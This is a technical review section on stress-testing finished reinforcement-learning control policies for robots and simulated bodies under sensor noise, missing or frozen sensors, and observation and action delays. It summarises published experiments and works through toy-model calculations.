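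The delay sweep can be summarised by a single number, the delay tolerance, which is the longest delay at which the policy keeps a stated share of its nominal return. In an invented example, a hopper scores 3000 without delay, and 2900, 2400, 900 and 400 at delays of 4, 8, 12 and 16 milliseconds. Its tolerance is 8 milliseconds at the 80 per cent level and 10.4 at the 50 per cent level, by interpolation between 8 and 12. The share has to be fixed before the sweep, because choosing it afterwards can make any policy look better. If the curve dips below the threshold and recovers at a longer delay, which might happen when the delay is close to a full gait period, the tolerance is the delay at the first crossing. For tasks where an idle or random policy scores far from zero, the share should be calculated on the return above that policy's score. Otherwise, a hopper that only stands still will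 count as a partial success.

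## Testing a finished policy with noisy, missing and stuck sensors

The effect of a sensor fault is easier to interpret when the learned policy is compared with an open-loop controller, which uses no sensor readings. If one bad reading makes the policy lose as much performance as the open-loop controller achieves, the policy was depending on a reading it could have done without. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) built such a controller in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* and compared it with four learning algorithms under the same faults.

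### Walking on a fixed schedule

Their controller gives each joint an oscillator, which sets the joint's target position:

q_i(t) = a_i sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i.

Here a_i is the amplitude of the joint's motion, b_i its midpoint, and φ_i a phase shift that determines which joints move together and which take turns. The phase θ_i advances at one of two speeds:

dθ_i/dt = ω_swing when sin(θ_i + φ_i) > 0, and ω_stance otherwise.

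Each speed covers half a cycle, so a full cycle takes π/ω_swing + π/ω_stance seconds. All joints share the same two speeds. The equations contain no measurement, so a program could compute every target before the episode starts. A joint-level controller then converts the targets into torques:

torque = k_p × (target position − actual position) − k_d × actual speed.

The simulated hopper's oscillators have only seven adjustable parameters: three amplitudes, two phase shifts and two speeds. Raffin and colleagues tuned them with CMA-ES, a search method that tries batches of settings and moves towards those with the highest returns.

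Soft actor-critic (SAC), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) train neural networks, while augmented random search (ARS) adjusts a linear policy by testing random changes to it. Each algorithm trained for one million steps with ten random seeds on each of five simulated bodies. The table gives the mean returns without any fault.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators |
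|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4514 | 796 | 265 | 1241 | 1235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10538 | 1770 | 11267 | 2195 | 2400 |
| Hopper | 4039 | 1817 | 1240 | 2538 | 1241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker2d | 3192 | 1817 | 563 | 444 | 1508 |

PPO has the same score and standard error for Hopper and Walker2d, so at least one of the entries is probably a copying mistake. The oscillators beat every learning algorithm on Swimmer, but reach only 23 per cent of SAC's return on HalfCheetah. Tripling their training budget raises their HalfCheetah return to 4003, still far below SAC's. Their Hopper score of 1241 is only a little above the return for standing still, so it could come from a body that barely moves forward.

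### One corrupted reading

Raffin and colleagues then froze the trained policies and corrupted only the first number in the observation, which for the hopper is the height of the torso. They added Gaussian noise to it, replaced it with zero, or replaced it with a constant 5. In a separate condition, they left the sensors alone and pushed the body with a force of 5 newtons in random directions about 50 times per episode.

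How abnormal these values are depends on the body. Zero is far below the hopper's usual height but close to a normal reading for HalfCheetah, whose height reading starts near zero. A constant 5 is far outside the usual range for both.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2024), in the journal version, plot scores for noise of 0.25 and 0.5 along with the other conditions. The plot pools the five tasks, with a random policy at 0 and the oscillators' best performance at 1. It shows the following:

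- SAC beats the oscillators on most tasks without faults, but its score deteriorates rapidly under noise and under both kinds of sensor failure.
- DDPG also degrades, and is not among the more robust algorithms.
- PPO and ARS hold up best of the four, though both still lose performance.
- The oscillators score the same under all the sensor faults and lose performance only when pushed.

Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on that first channel. The resulting policy withstood the faults much better than the one trained with ordinary SAC. They conclude that it had learned to ignore the channel, and that the ordinary policy was highly sensitive to a reading it did not need.

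This can happen with the one-variable body from the first section if it has a second sensor that also reports x, so that the policy is u = −(K₁x₁ + K₂x₂). With exact readings, only K₁ + K₂ affects the body, and every pair of gains that adds up to 1.2 gives the same minimal variance. Policies that differ widely in how they use the first sensor can therefore have the same return in a clean simulator.

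| K₁ and K₂ | Exact readings | Noise of variance V = W on sensor 1 | Sensor 1 reads zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and −1.8 | 1.00 W | 10.00 W | grows without limit |
| 1.2 and 0 | 1.00 W | 2.44 W | grows without limit |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.00 W | 1.36 W | 1.56 W |
| 0 and 1.2 | 1.00 W | 1.00 W | 1.00 W |

Noise on sensor 1 adds K₁²V to the variance, so even a little of it during training makes K₁ = 0 the best choice. Raffin and colleagues infer this pattern for SAC. A dropped reading can be worse than a noisy one (last column) because noise leaves the feedback intact, while a reading fixed at zero removes part of it, and the rest may be too weak to hold the body up. A reading stuck at another constant c removes the same feedback and also shifts the resting point, to −1.5c if the gains are split evenly.

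The policy can ignore a reading only if other readings give the same information or the task doesn't require it. With a single sensor on this unstable body, the best gain never goes below 0.37, however noisy the sensor is, because with a lower gain the body would fall. The hopper's height reading is probably redundant, since its tilt and joint angles determine its height whenever the foot is on the ground.

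### How far the comparison reaches

The experiment supports the claim about SAC better than it supports the claim about the sensor. Raffin and colleagues cite the oscillators as further evidence that the first reading isn't essential, but the oscillators get a quarter of SAC's return on HalfCheetah, so they can't show that a policy could match SAC without the reading. The SAC policy trained with noise is stronger evidence. Training SAC without the reading and comparing results task by task would test the claim directly.

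The oscillators' immunity to sensor faults is also partly a result of how the test was designed. Their joint-level controller needs each joint's actual position and speed. In the published code for the Swimmer task, it gets both directly from the simulator, so a fault added to the observation can't affect it. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment because, they argue, real robots usually accept position commands.

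The oscillators are open-loop only in their targets, and the commands that track those targets depend on joint readings. Noise on these readings could therefore disturb the oscillators badly on one body and slightly on another, depending on the gain k_p. The listed k_p for the hopper is 10, so an error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle changes the command by 1, the largest command allowed. For HalfCheetah, the listed k_p is 1, so the same error changes the command by only 0.1.

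A policy that ignores its sensors would pass every test of sensor faults, so a push test should accompany the noise test. An open-loop controller, for example, can't detect that the body has tipped, and Raffin and colleagues say it can't recover from a potential fall.

The channel was also only one of many, so SAC's losses are weak evidence of how it would perform with noise on all its readings at once.

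### The same controllers on a robot

Raffin and colleagues also tested SAC and the oscillators on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints and a spring between each motor and its link. They trained both in a simulator that modelled the springs but not the motors' dynamics, and they did not vary the simulator's properties or tune the reward. Both controllers sent target joint positions 60 times a second, so the joint-level loop was the same for each. The reward was distance covered in five seconds.

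| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5 per cent |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65 per cent |

According to the paper, the oscillators produced the fastest walking gait recorded for this robot, at 0.36 metres a second. The SAC policy's rapidly changing commands made the robot move jerkily, which could damage the motors.

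This result gives the same ranking as the simulated faults, but it doesn't isolate sensor noise. The robot also differs from the simulator in its motors, timing and contact with the ground, and any of these could make a policy that depends on fast switching fail. All ten test runs used one trained policy, so they don't measure variation between training seeds. The comparison deliberately omits the usual protective training methods, so it shows how plain SAC performs on this robot, and SAC with those methods might have walked.

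### Noise on every reading

You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, tested finished policies with noise on all readings. Their method adds a term to SAC's reward that encourages predictable behaviour. Total correlation measures how much shorter the description of a run becomes when its states and actions are all encoded together instead of separately. Maximising it favours regular, repetitive gaits, which brings the policy closer to open-loop behaviour but still lets it react.

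One study trained policies on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, where each task involves controlling a simulated body and has a maximum score of 1000, with 20 seeds per task. It then added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.1 to every observation and ran 30 episodes per policy. The study's own method had the highest pooled score at every noise level.

Part of that lead existed before any noise was added. You et al. report clean scores of 933 for their method and 683 for SAC on Hopper Stand, and 944 and 738 on Quadruped Walk. They divide each score by the best method's score on the task. Averaging their clean results in the same way gives 1.00 for their method and 0.90 for SAC. A plot of noisy scores on this scale combines how well a policy performs without noise and how much of its score it keeps under noise.

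*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) also gives each method's noisy score as a percentage of its own clean score, which separates robustness to noise from clean performance. The text defines these percentages as the share of the score kept, although the caption calls them drops. The paper proposes a method that rewards predictable behaviour and tests it on six locomotion tasks with 20 seeds each. It compares the method with SAC, with RPC, which limits how much information about the state the policy uses, and with LZ-SAC, which rewards action sequences that compress well.

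| Noise on every reading | SAC | Trajectory entropy | RPC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95.5 % | 97.6 % | 97.0 % | 95.7 % |
| 0.04 | 90.7 % | 92.9 % | 91.9 % | 83.9 % |
| 0.06 | 86.1 % | 87.6 % | 87.0 % | 78.1 % |
| 0.08 | 81.6 % | 83.5 % | 83.4 % | 74.4 % |
| 0.10 | 77.7 % | 78.8 % | 79.9 % | 73.1 % |

The paper emphasises that at noise of 0.04 the new method scores 0.92 on the pooled scale and SAC 0.72. However, SAC averages only 0.80 without noise, so it keeps 90.7 per cent of its clean score. The new method keeps about two percentage points more at that noise level and one point more at 0.10. LZ-SAC keeps a smaller share than ordinary SAC at every noise level except the lowest, so simpler behaviour does not always help.

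Ordinary SAC loses about a fifth of its score on average at noise of 0.10, a moderate loss. It may still have collapsed on one body and lost almost nothing on another.

The same paper also adds noise to the commands, which does much less damage. SAC keeps 97.6 per cent of its score with command noise of 0.10, against 77.7 per cent with the same noise on its readings. This is probably because, as in the one-variable loop, the feedback gain multiplies an error in the reading but not an error in the command. SAC keeps nearly the same share of its score with noise of 0.02 on its readings (95.5 per cent) as with 0.15 on its commands (95.6 per cent), which would put its effective gain at about 7.5. This estimate is crude because it combines six tasks and dozens of channels, but the first section gives reason to expect a gain far above 1 after training with exact readings.

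Other experiments had similar outcomes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-examines results from Robust Gymnasium, a robustness benchmark. PPO was trained on HalfCheetah without noise and then tested with noise of 0.10 and 0.15. Noise on the sensor readings caused large performance losses at both levels. Noise on the commands caused smaller losses, but they rose more steeply between the two levels.

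Low-precision arithmetic seems to reduce a policy's sensitivity to sensor noise. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained SAC policies whose weights and internal signals had two or three bits each, so that a small chip could run them. They added noise of up to 0.5 to the normalised sensor readings in five MuJoCo tasks. They tested ten trained policies per condition and kept the normalising statistics frozen. The low-precision policies matched or beat the full-precision ones at the higher noise levels.

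The proposed explanation is that rounding maps similar readings to the same value, which filters out small errors. When a small error does cross a rounding boundary, the input jumps, so training favours policies whose commands stay stable across neighbouring values. That is plausible, but most of the low-precision networks were also much smaller, so the test can't separate the effect of rounding from the effect of size. On Hopper and Humanoid, each hidden layer had 16 units, compared with SAC's usual 256.

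Their results also suggest that some tasks need more precise readings than others. SAC generally matched its full-precision score with as few as three bits, but on HalfCheetah the return began to fall at five bits, and it also fell when they rounded only the inputs. The policies were trained with the rounding, so some of HalfCheetah's highest scores evidently depend on fine readings. By contrast, noise had little effect on policies for a simulated forestry vehicle.

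### Missing and stuck sensors

Tests that disable whole sensors are rarer. *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots with intermittent readings, notes that few studies have made sensor dropout their main subject. The suite by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues includes dropped and stuck sensors, but its policies learn with those faults present, so it doesn't test policies trained without them.

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest frozen-policy test on a walking robot. They tested a finished policy that can control several kinds of legged robot on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres a second. They built 37 faults, including constant offsets, stuck readings, drift, dropouts, spikes and false foot contacts. They ran 20 of these faults from 16 random starts each, both with and without a sideways push, for a total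 of 640 episodes.

The robot walked properly in 259 of the 640 episodes with faults (40 per cent), meaning that it finished the 20 seconds without falling and kept its average velocity close to the command. In another 114 it stayed upright but missed the commanded speed or direction, so counting only falls would have left out almost a third of the failures. Some failures would have happened without the faults, since the fault-free robot walked properly in 75 of 96 episodes (78 per cent) with the same mix of pushed and unpushed runs.

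The damage depended on the sensor. False readings from the front-left foot contact sensor did no measurable harm, with 76 of 96 episodes successful. A constant error of 0.3 radians per second in the gyroscope's turning rate stopped the robot from walking properly in all 16 test episodes. Steering may explain part of that failure, because a policy that tries to keep the measured turning rate at zero will turn the body in the opposite direction to the error. At 0.3 radians per second, the body turns nearly a full circle in 20 seconds.

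The overall rate applies only to this list of faults. Ziegler and colleagues chose ten of the main faults after seeing how their diagnostic method performed on them, and the robot walked less often under the chosen faults (92 of 288 episodes) than under the rest (167 of 352). They describe the suite as a constructed stress test and make no claim about how often such faults occur on hardware.

Their repair experiment bears on the question that Raffin and colleagues raised. If a faulty sensor's healthy reading varies strongly over the gait cycle, they replaced the reading with its average healthy value at that point in the cycle. For other sensors, they estimated a constant error and subtracted it, except for foot contacts, where they supplied a fixed normal value. Applying these repairs to the sensor known to be faulty raised the number of successful walks from 259 to 451. With an offset of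 0.3 in one thigh joint's encoder, the robot walked in 3 of 16 episodes, and with the averaged value it walked in all 16. As long as the other sensors worked, giving the policy a plausible value for that joint mattered far more than giving it the true position.

*Blind Dexterity* (2026) trained a humanoid walking policy without the inertial readings such policies usually receive. On a real robot, the policy walked and recovered from pushes using only its joint encoders. It could infer the direction of the ground from how its feet and joints moved. Together with the gyroscope result on the quadruped, this suggests that a bad inertial reading can stop a policy trained to use it, even if a policy trained without the sensor could walk, though the two experiments used different robots.

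A stuck sensor can do more damage than a missing one. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two large pretrained policies for robot arms, π0.5 and GR00T, which take camera images and a written instruction. Each robot had a camera on the scene and one on its wrist. The researchers either replaced one camera's image with a black frame or repeated the frame from the moment the fault began.

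With the scene camera black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9 per cent of simulated episodes and GR00T in 51.6 per cent. With the scene camera frozen, success was between 5.8 and 9.3 per cent. Wrist-camera faults lowered success further, to 12 to 13 per cent for a black image and at most 3.6 per cent for a frozen one.

For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the policies' movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as they would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, they bore almost no relation to the correct direction. This is expected, because a stuck reading becomes more out of date with every step. A black image changed the direction of movement at once but led to less violent motion. With GR00T, a joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3 per cent of episodes when the wrist camera image was black and in 82.0 per cent when it was frozen.

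The timing of the fault also matters. When the scene camera failed only after π0.5 had closed its gripper, the policy still succeeded in 66.0 per cent of episodes with a black image but in 6.7 per cent with a frozen one. Current joint readings helped more with a black image than with a frozen one. When the image is frozen, the policy receives current joint positions that do not match the old picture of the arm.

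Suh and colleagues repeated part of the test on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in all 10 trials with working cameras, in 9 of 10 with the scene camera black and in 5 of 10 with it frozen. It failed every trial whenever the wrist camera was black or frozen. Ten trials are too few to establish the difference between 9 and 5, though the difference was in the same direction in simulation.

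A constant error in a sensor reading can hurt a policy more than having no reading at all. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), policies trained with random position errors of 1 centimetre kept more than 60 per cent of their performance when those errors grew to 3 centimetres. But in a task with a syringe, larger constant offsets reduced performance below that of a policy that used only the hand's joint sensors, with no estimates of the objects' positions.

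## Testing a finished policy with delayed readings and delayed commands

Many published figures on delay are for policies that learned under the delay, and they are easy to misread as results for frozen policies. For example, in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran standard algorithms on four simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), with every reading arriving a fixed number of control steps late. The table gives average returns over the four tasks, scaled so that SAC's return without delay is 100. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG.

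| Algorithm | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100 | 40.3 | 20.5 | 5.3 | −1.0 |
| TD3 | 96.3 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| DDPG | 49.6 | 13.3 | 5.9 | −1.3 | −2.2 |

One step of delay reduces SAC's return by 60 per cent, and four steps remove almost all of it. But each policy trained from scratch for two million steps in the delayed simulator, so the table shows how well an algorithm learns under delay.

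A frozen policy could do better or worse than these numbers. In principle, training under delay should do at least as well, since the algorithm could always arrive at the frozen policy, but the learning can go wrong. SAC trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and the critic normally receives the same late readings as the policy. When Wang and colleagues gave the critic the true states, which a training program can recover from its records afterwards, the score at one step of delay rose from 40.3 to 92.9, even though the policy still received only the late reading. Most of SAC's loss at one step is therefore a failure of learning, and the four bodies remain controllable.

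Wang and colleagues give their delays only in steps, so at Gymnasium's default settings their "1 step" column includes both an 8-millisecond delay in Hopper and a 50-millisecond delay in HalfCheetah. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested action and observation delays from 0 to 20 steps, but they too scored each algorithm after it had trained with the delay.

There is therefore little evidence that a frozen policy collapses at one step of delay. The one-variable example shows that it can happen, since the gain of 1.2 was the best in the clean simulator but diverged when readings arrived one step late. Establishing it for Hopper or Ant would require training SAC without delay and then testing it with delay, which neither study does.

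### Late commands on two balancing machines

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) tests finished policies on two simulated laboratory machines. One is a plate that two motors tilt to keep a ball at its centre, and the other is a cart that moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. In both, the policy sets the motor voltage directly every 2 milliseconds, so a delay in its commands affects all of the feedback.

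Plain PPO trained in one simulator with every parameter at its nominal value. Two other methods trained across many simulators with different masses, friction, motor constants and action delays. EPOpt concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst, while SPOTA, the paper's own method, keeps adding simulators until its estimate of the remaining performance gap is small enough. For these two methods, the action delays ranged from 0 to 30 steps (60 milliseconds) for the ball and from 0 to 10 steps (20 milliseconds) for the pole.

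Muratore and colleagues then changed one simulator parameter at a time and ran each finished policy 360 times per setting, using the same starting states for all policies. Plain PPO was less robust than the other two to action delay and to changes in ball mass and friction, and its returns varied more. The paper plots these returns but does not tabulate them, so it does not give the exact share of return kept at a given delay.

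The comparison probably understates how fragile a policy trained in a perfect simulator would be, because all the policies were trained with noisy readings, including errors of 0.5 degrees in angles and 2 degrees a second in angular speeds. Training with noise favours lower gains, which tolerate more delay. EPOpt and SPOTA were also trained with every parameter randomised at once, so some of their advantage under delay may come from training with varied friction or mass.

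A policy that lets the pole fall at a delay of 20 milliseconds has failed well below the physical limit of the task. The pole is about 18 centimetres long, and with the cart held still its tilt grows exponentially at a rate of about 9 per second, so the linear limit from the first section is about 220 milliseconds.

### Delays that vary

On a legged robot with a camera, some readings arrive later than others. Imai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization*, timed each stage on Unitree's four-legged A1 robot. A depth image took 33 milliseconds, while a joint reading and the motor response took 2.5 milliseconds each. The policy network took 4 milliseconds to process joint readings alone and 40 when it also processed images. When the network uses images, a command therefore reaches the motors about 45 milliseconds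 after the joint reading it depends on and about 75 milliseconds after the image.

The policy sends target joint angles every 40 milliseconds. Imai and colleagues trained several versions with PPO in simulation and tested them with random delays of 40 to 120 milliseconds, or one to three control steps. Their own method randomises the delay of each kind of reading separately during training. For the joint readings, it draws one delay of up to 40 milliseconds per episode. For the images, it stores the last 16 frames, splits them into four blocks and picks one frame at random from each, so the newest selected image is between 0 and 120 milliseconds old.

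Another policy was trained with one fixed delay, of unstated length, for all readings. It did well in training but far worse in the test environment with random delays. Imai and colleagues plot that result and give numbers for a harder test, in which the obstacles also move.

| Delay during training | Distance travelled | Steps in contact with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 ± 1.7 | 401.5 ± 118.0 |
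| One fixed delay | 9.9 ± 2.7 | 545.9 ± 119.9 |
| Random, separate for joints and images | 11.4 ± 1.9 | 84.4 ± 22.9 |

The policy trained at a fixed delay travelled 87 per cent as far as the one trained with random delays, but it touched obstacles in 6.5 times as many steps. It even collided more than the policy trained without delay, so a test that recorded only distance would have rated it a near success. (The paper describes the gap between 401.5 and 84.4 as a reduction of 475 per cent. It is a reduction of 79 per cent.)

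These numbers support the claim that tolerance of one delay doesn't carry over to varying delay, but the tests combined random delays with moving obstacles. The table has no matching scores with undelayed readings, so we don't know how much delay alone reduced performance.

Varying delay is harder because a policy can learn to compensate for a delay that never changes. The one-variable body from the first section shows how. Suppose the reading is always one step old, and the policy also remembers its last command. It can then estimate the present position as

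x̂(t) = 1.2 x(t−1) + u(t−1),

and issue the command u(t) = −1.2 x̂(t). The estimate misses only the latest push, and the variance of x is 2.44 W, better than any fixed gain can do without memory. Now freeze this policy and change the delay. With fresh readings the policy still treats each one as a step old, and corrects for motion that has not happened yet.

| Actual delay | Gain of 0.5, no memory | Policy with memory, designed for one step |
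|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 W | grows without limit |
| One step | 3.70 W | 2.44 W |
| Two steps | 17.6 W | grows without limit |

With no delay, the swings more than double at every step, and with a second step of delay they grow by 54 per cent a step. Compensation makes the policy better at the delay it was designed for and much worse at the others. The policies of Imai and colleagues receive the last executed commands along with the joint readings, so training at one delay could have made them depend on that delay in a similar way, though Imai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

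A varying delay also distorts apparent speed. If an object moves at a constant speed and the image delay grows from one step to two, two successive images show it in the same place. When the delay shrinks back to one step, the object seems to move twice as fast as it does. A policy that judges speed from stacked images, as this one does, would misjudge the speed of a moving obstacle in both cases.

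Wang and colleagues tested a varying delay that fits this account. At each step their wrapper advances the reading by zero, one or two time steps, which keeps readings in order and lets the delay vary between zero and a maximum. If the three moves are equally likely, the average delay is half the maximum. SAC without memory scored 44.6 with a delay of up to two steps and 40.3 with a fixed delay of one. It scored 18.1 with up to four steps and 20.5 with a fixed two, then 5.0 with up to eight and 5.3 with a fixed four. At the same average delay, irregularity did little to lower this algorithm's scores.

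A method that acts on a prediction of the present state did worse when the delay varied. It scored 73.0 with a fixed delay of 12 steps and 58.1 with a delay that varied up to 12 steps, even though the varying delay was shorter on average. These policies had trained with the varying delay, so a frozen policy trained without it would probably do worse. Timestamps would show how old each reading is. Wang and colleagues propose using them in future work but note that some sensors don't supply them.

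### When late readings and late commands are interchangeable

The first section showed for a simple gain that only the total delay around the loop matters. The same holds for any frozen policy π that computes its command from the current reading. If readings are d steps late, the actuator executes π(s(t−d)) at time t, where s is the state. If commands are d steps late instead, the actuator executes at time t the command issued at time t−d, which is also π(s(t−d)). The body receives the same commands at the same times in both cases, so it moves the same way.

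Wang and colleagues give the general theorem, which also covers random delays, and count the network's computing time as part of the total delay. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokhin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) also treats changes in the environment during the network's computation as observation delay. An experimenter can therefore apply the whole delay to either the readings or the commands, provided the first d commands of the episode are the same in both cases and a few other conditions hold.

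If a policy receives its own past commands as input, the equivalence between delayed readings and delayed commands requires that these be the commands it issued, not the commands the actuator executed. Suppose it receives the last executed command. When readings are d steps late, the policy gets a reading from d steps ago and the command it issued one step ago. When commands are d steps late, it gets a current reading and the command it issued d + 1 steps ago. These inputs differ, so the two tests can give different returns.

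An action delay can fully replace sensor delay only if all sensors also share the same delay. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a paper on training robot hands to use contact sensing, delays joint positions by 50 milliseconds and contact readings by 50 to 100 milliseconds. An action delay of 50 milliseconds can replace the shared part, but the extra 0 to 50 milliseconds must still be applied to the contact readings. On the A1 robot, images have about 30 milliseconds of extra delay.

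Reward timing doesn't affect how a frozen policy moves, but it can change the score slightly. For example, if the simulator penalizes each command when the policy issues it, the last d commands of an episode count against the score without ever taking effect. Reward timing matters more while a policy is still learning, though Dulac-Arnold and colleagues saw a significant drop in performance only when they raised the reward delay to 100 steps.

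The fast motor loop inside many robots creates a larger difference. On the A1, as on Spot, a simple control law turns the policy's target angles into torques, here 400 times a second:

torque = 40 × (target − angle) − 0.6 × speed.

When only the target is delayed, the motor loop still uses the current angle and speed in this formula, but delaying the torque makes them old as well and can make the loop itself unstable. For a joint with an assumed moment of inertia of 0.01 kg m², the loop's crossover frequency is about 79 radians per second and its phase margin is 0.87 radians, so its delay margin is 0.87/79 seconds, or 11 milliseconds. A 40-millisecond delay on the target does not affect this loop's stability, while the same delay on the torque makes the joint oscillate whatever the policy does. On such a robot, late observations are therefore equivalent to late targets but not to late torques.

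### Large policies that issue several commands at a time

For policies built on large pretrained models, computing time is often the main source of delay. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that the first stage of computation alone takes 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card for π0, a 3-billion-parameter model with a control step of 20 milliseconds. A version of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, takes 321 milliseconds even after being optimised for speed. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a newer model, GR00T N1.7, runs 19.3 times a second, or about 52 milliseconds per call.

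An action-chunking policy outputs a list of commands, called a chunk, for the next several control steps, and the robot executes part of each chunk before it needs the next. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines the inference delay as the time between capturing a reading and having the corresponding chunk ready. During that time, the robot can stop and wait or continue with the old chunk. If it continues and the delay is d steps, it skips the first d commands of the new chunk because their time has passed.

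Unlike a single command, a chunk includes a command that the policy planned for the moment d steps after the reading, so an inference delay doesn't make the executed command late in the usual sense. However, the new chunk may follow a different plan from the old one. If the old chunk was taking the arm above an obstacle and the new one passes below it, the arm jerks at the switch. Averaging the two chunks reduces the jerk, but the averaged path may run into the obstacle.

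Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence propose real-time chunking (RTC), which changes how the program generates a chunk without retraining the network. Their policies use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a chunk in several small steps. At each step, RTC adds a correction that pulls the new chunk towards the unexecuted part of the old one. The correction has full weight on the first d commands, which the robot will execute from the old chunk anyway. Its weight then decays exponentially over the remaining overlap and is zero beyond the end of the old chunk.

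The paper first tests RTC on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, under force control and with noise on the commands. The policies planned 8 steps ahead, and delays ranged from 0 to 4 steps, with 2048 runs per condition. RTC had the highest success rates, and its lead over the next-best method grew with the delay. Averaging overlapping chunks did poorly even without delay. The paper gives the success rates as curves and the delays only in steps.

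The robot test used π0.5, planning 50 steps of 20 milliseconds, on a pair of arms that lit a candle, plugged in cables, folded laundry, made a bed and cleared dishes. RTC's own computation took 97 milliseconds, and the network connection added 10 to 20. Black and colleagues then injected a further 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. They ran 10 trials for each combination of task, method and delay, for a total of 480 episodes. They measured throughput, which is the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

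| Injected delay | Total delay with RTC | Stop and wait | Average overlapping chunks | RTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 6 steps, 110 ms | slower than RTC | runs | best throughput |
| 100 ms | about 11 steps, 210 ms | throughput falls | protective stop | no loss |
| 200 ms | about 16 steps, 310 ms | throughput falls further | protective stop | no loss |

The averaging methods made the arms oscillate so strongly that the robot's safety system stopped them. All three approaches ran the same trained policy, so how well the robot tolerates inference delay depends on the program that executes the chunks as well as on the policy.

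Waiting accounts for part of the loss in the stop-and-wait column. That method executes 25 commands in half a second, then pauses for about 90 milliseconds, or about 290 with the longest injected delay. The longest delay therefore reduces the share of time the arms are moving from 85 to 63 per cent, which would cut throughput by a quarter even if movements succeeded as often as before. Black and colleagues also compared progress with the pauses removed, and RTC still finished tasks sooner, which they attribute to fewer mistakes and retries. The gap in final score was large for lighting a candle, the only task in which the robot could not try again.

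These results apply to arms that can hold their position while they wait. A running or balancing robot cannot do this, and Black and colleagues note that they tested legged locomotion only in simulation.

Slow tasks are also a poor test of delay, because when fresher readings bring no gain, a policy can pass without being able to react quickly. Black and colleagues built a new simulated benchmark because policies can succeed almost perfectly on most existing ones while executing long chunks without using new readings. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* reports that a fast policy, which takes only 6.1 milliseconds per call, succeeded in 55.9 per cent of simulated trials with chunks of 8 commands, but in 50.6 per cent when it computed a new chunk at every step.

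Some researchers avoid the problem by building the delay into the policy. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the policies for a real robot compute each chunk from a reading at least one step old, so the next chunk is ready on time. The researchers chose that delay from the measured computing time, so a slower computer or network could cause a delay the policy was not built for.

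## Training under the same noise and delay to see whether the task is still solvable

When a frozen policy loses most of its return under delay, the cause may be that the policy relied on fresh readings or that no controller could do the task well with readings that late. Training a new policy under the same delay helps to distinguish these causes. If the new policy recovers the return, the task is still solvable and the frozen policy was brittle. If the return stays low, the delay may have made the task harder for every policy, or the learning algorithm may have failed to find a good policy that exists. The interpretation of much of the published evidence depends on whether the algorithm failed in this way.

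For the one-variable body from the first section, a short calculation gives the best policies and therefore the exact split. The table lists the variance of x under three policies: the gain that was best in the clean simulator, the best fixed gain under each fault, and the best policy of any kind, which may use all its past readings and commands.

| Condition | Frozen gain of 1.2 | Best fixed gain for the fault | Best policy with memory |
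|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, immediate readings | 1.00 W | 1.00 W | 1.00 W |
| Readings one step late | grows without limit | 3.56 W | 2.44 W |
| Readings two steps late | grows without limit | 10.0 W | 4.51 W |
| Readings five steps late | grows without limit | no gain works | 18.0 W |
| Noise of variance V = W | 2.44 W | 1.95 W | 1.95 W |

The last column extends the estimate from the previous section, which combines the old reading with the commands issued since. With readings d steps late, that estimate misses the last d pushes. Each push grows by 20 per cent a step until a command can answer it, so the smallest possible variance is

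S = W (1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44^d).

With a one-step delay, training with memory turns a variance that grows without limit into 2.44 W, so the collapse was almost entirely the policy's own. The rise from 1.00 W to 2.44 W is the price of the delay, and no policy avoids it. Noise gives a different split. The frozen gain loses 1.44 W, and a gain chosen for the noise recovers only 0.49 W of that. Memory adds nothing here, because the policy tries to bring the body to zero at every step, and its best guess before each new reading is therefore always zero. (On a body with momentum, past readings would help.)

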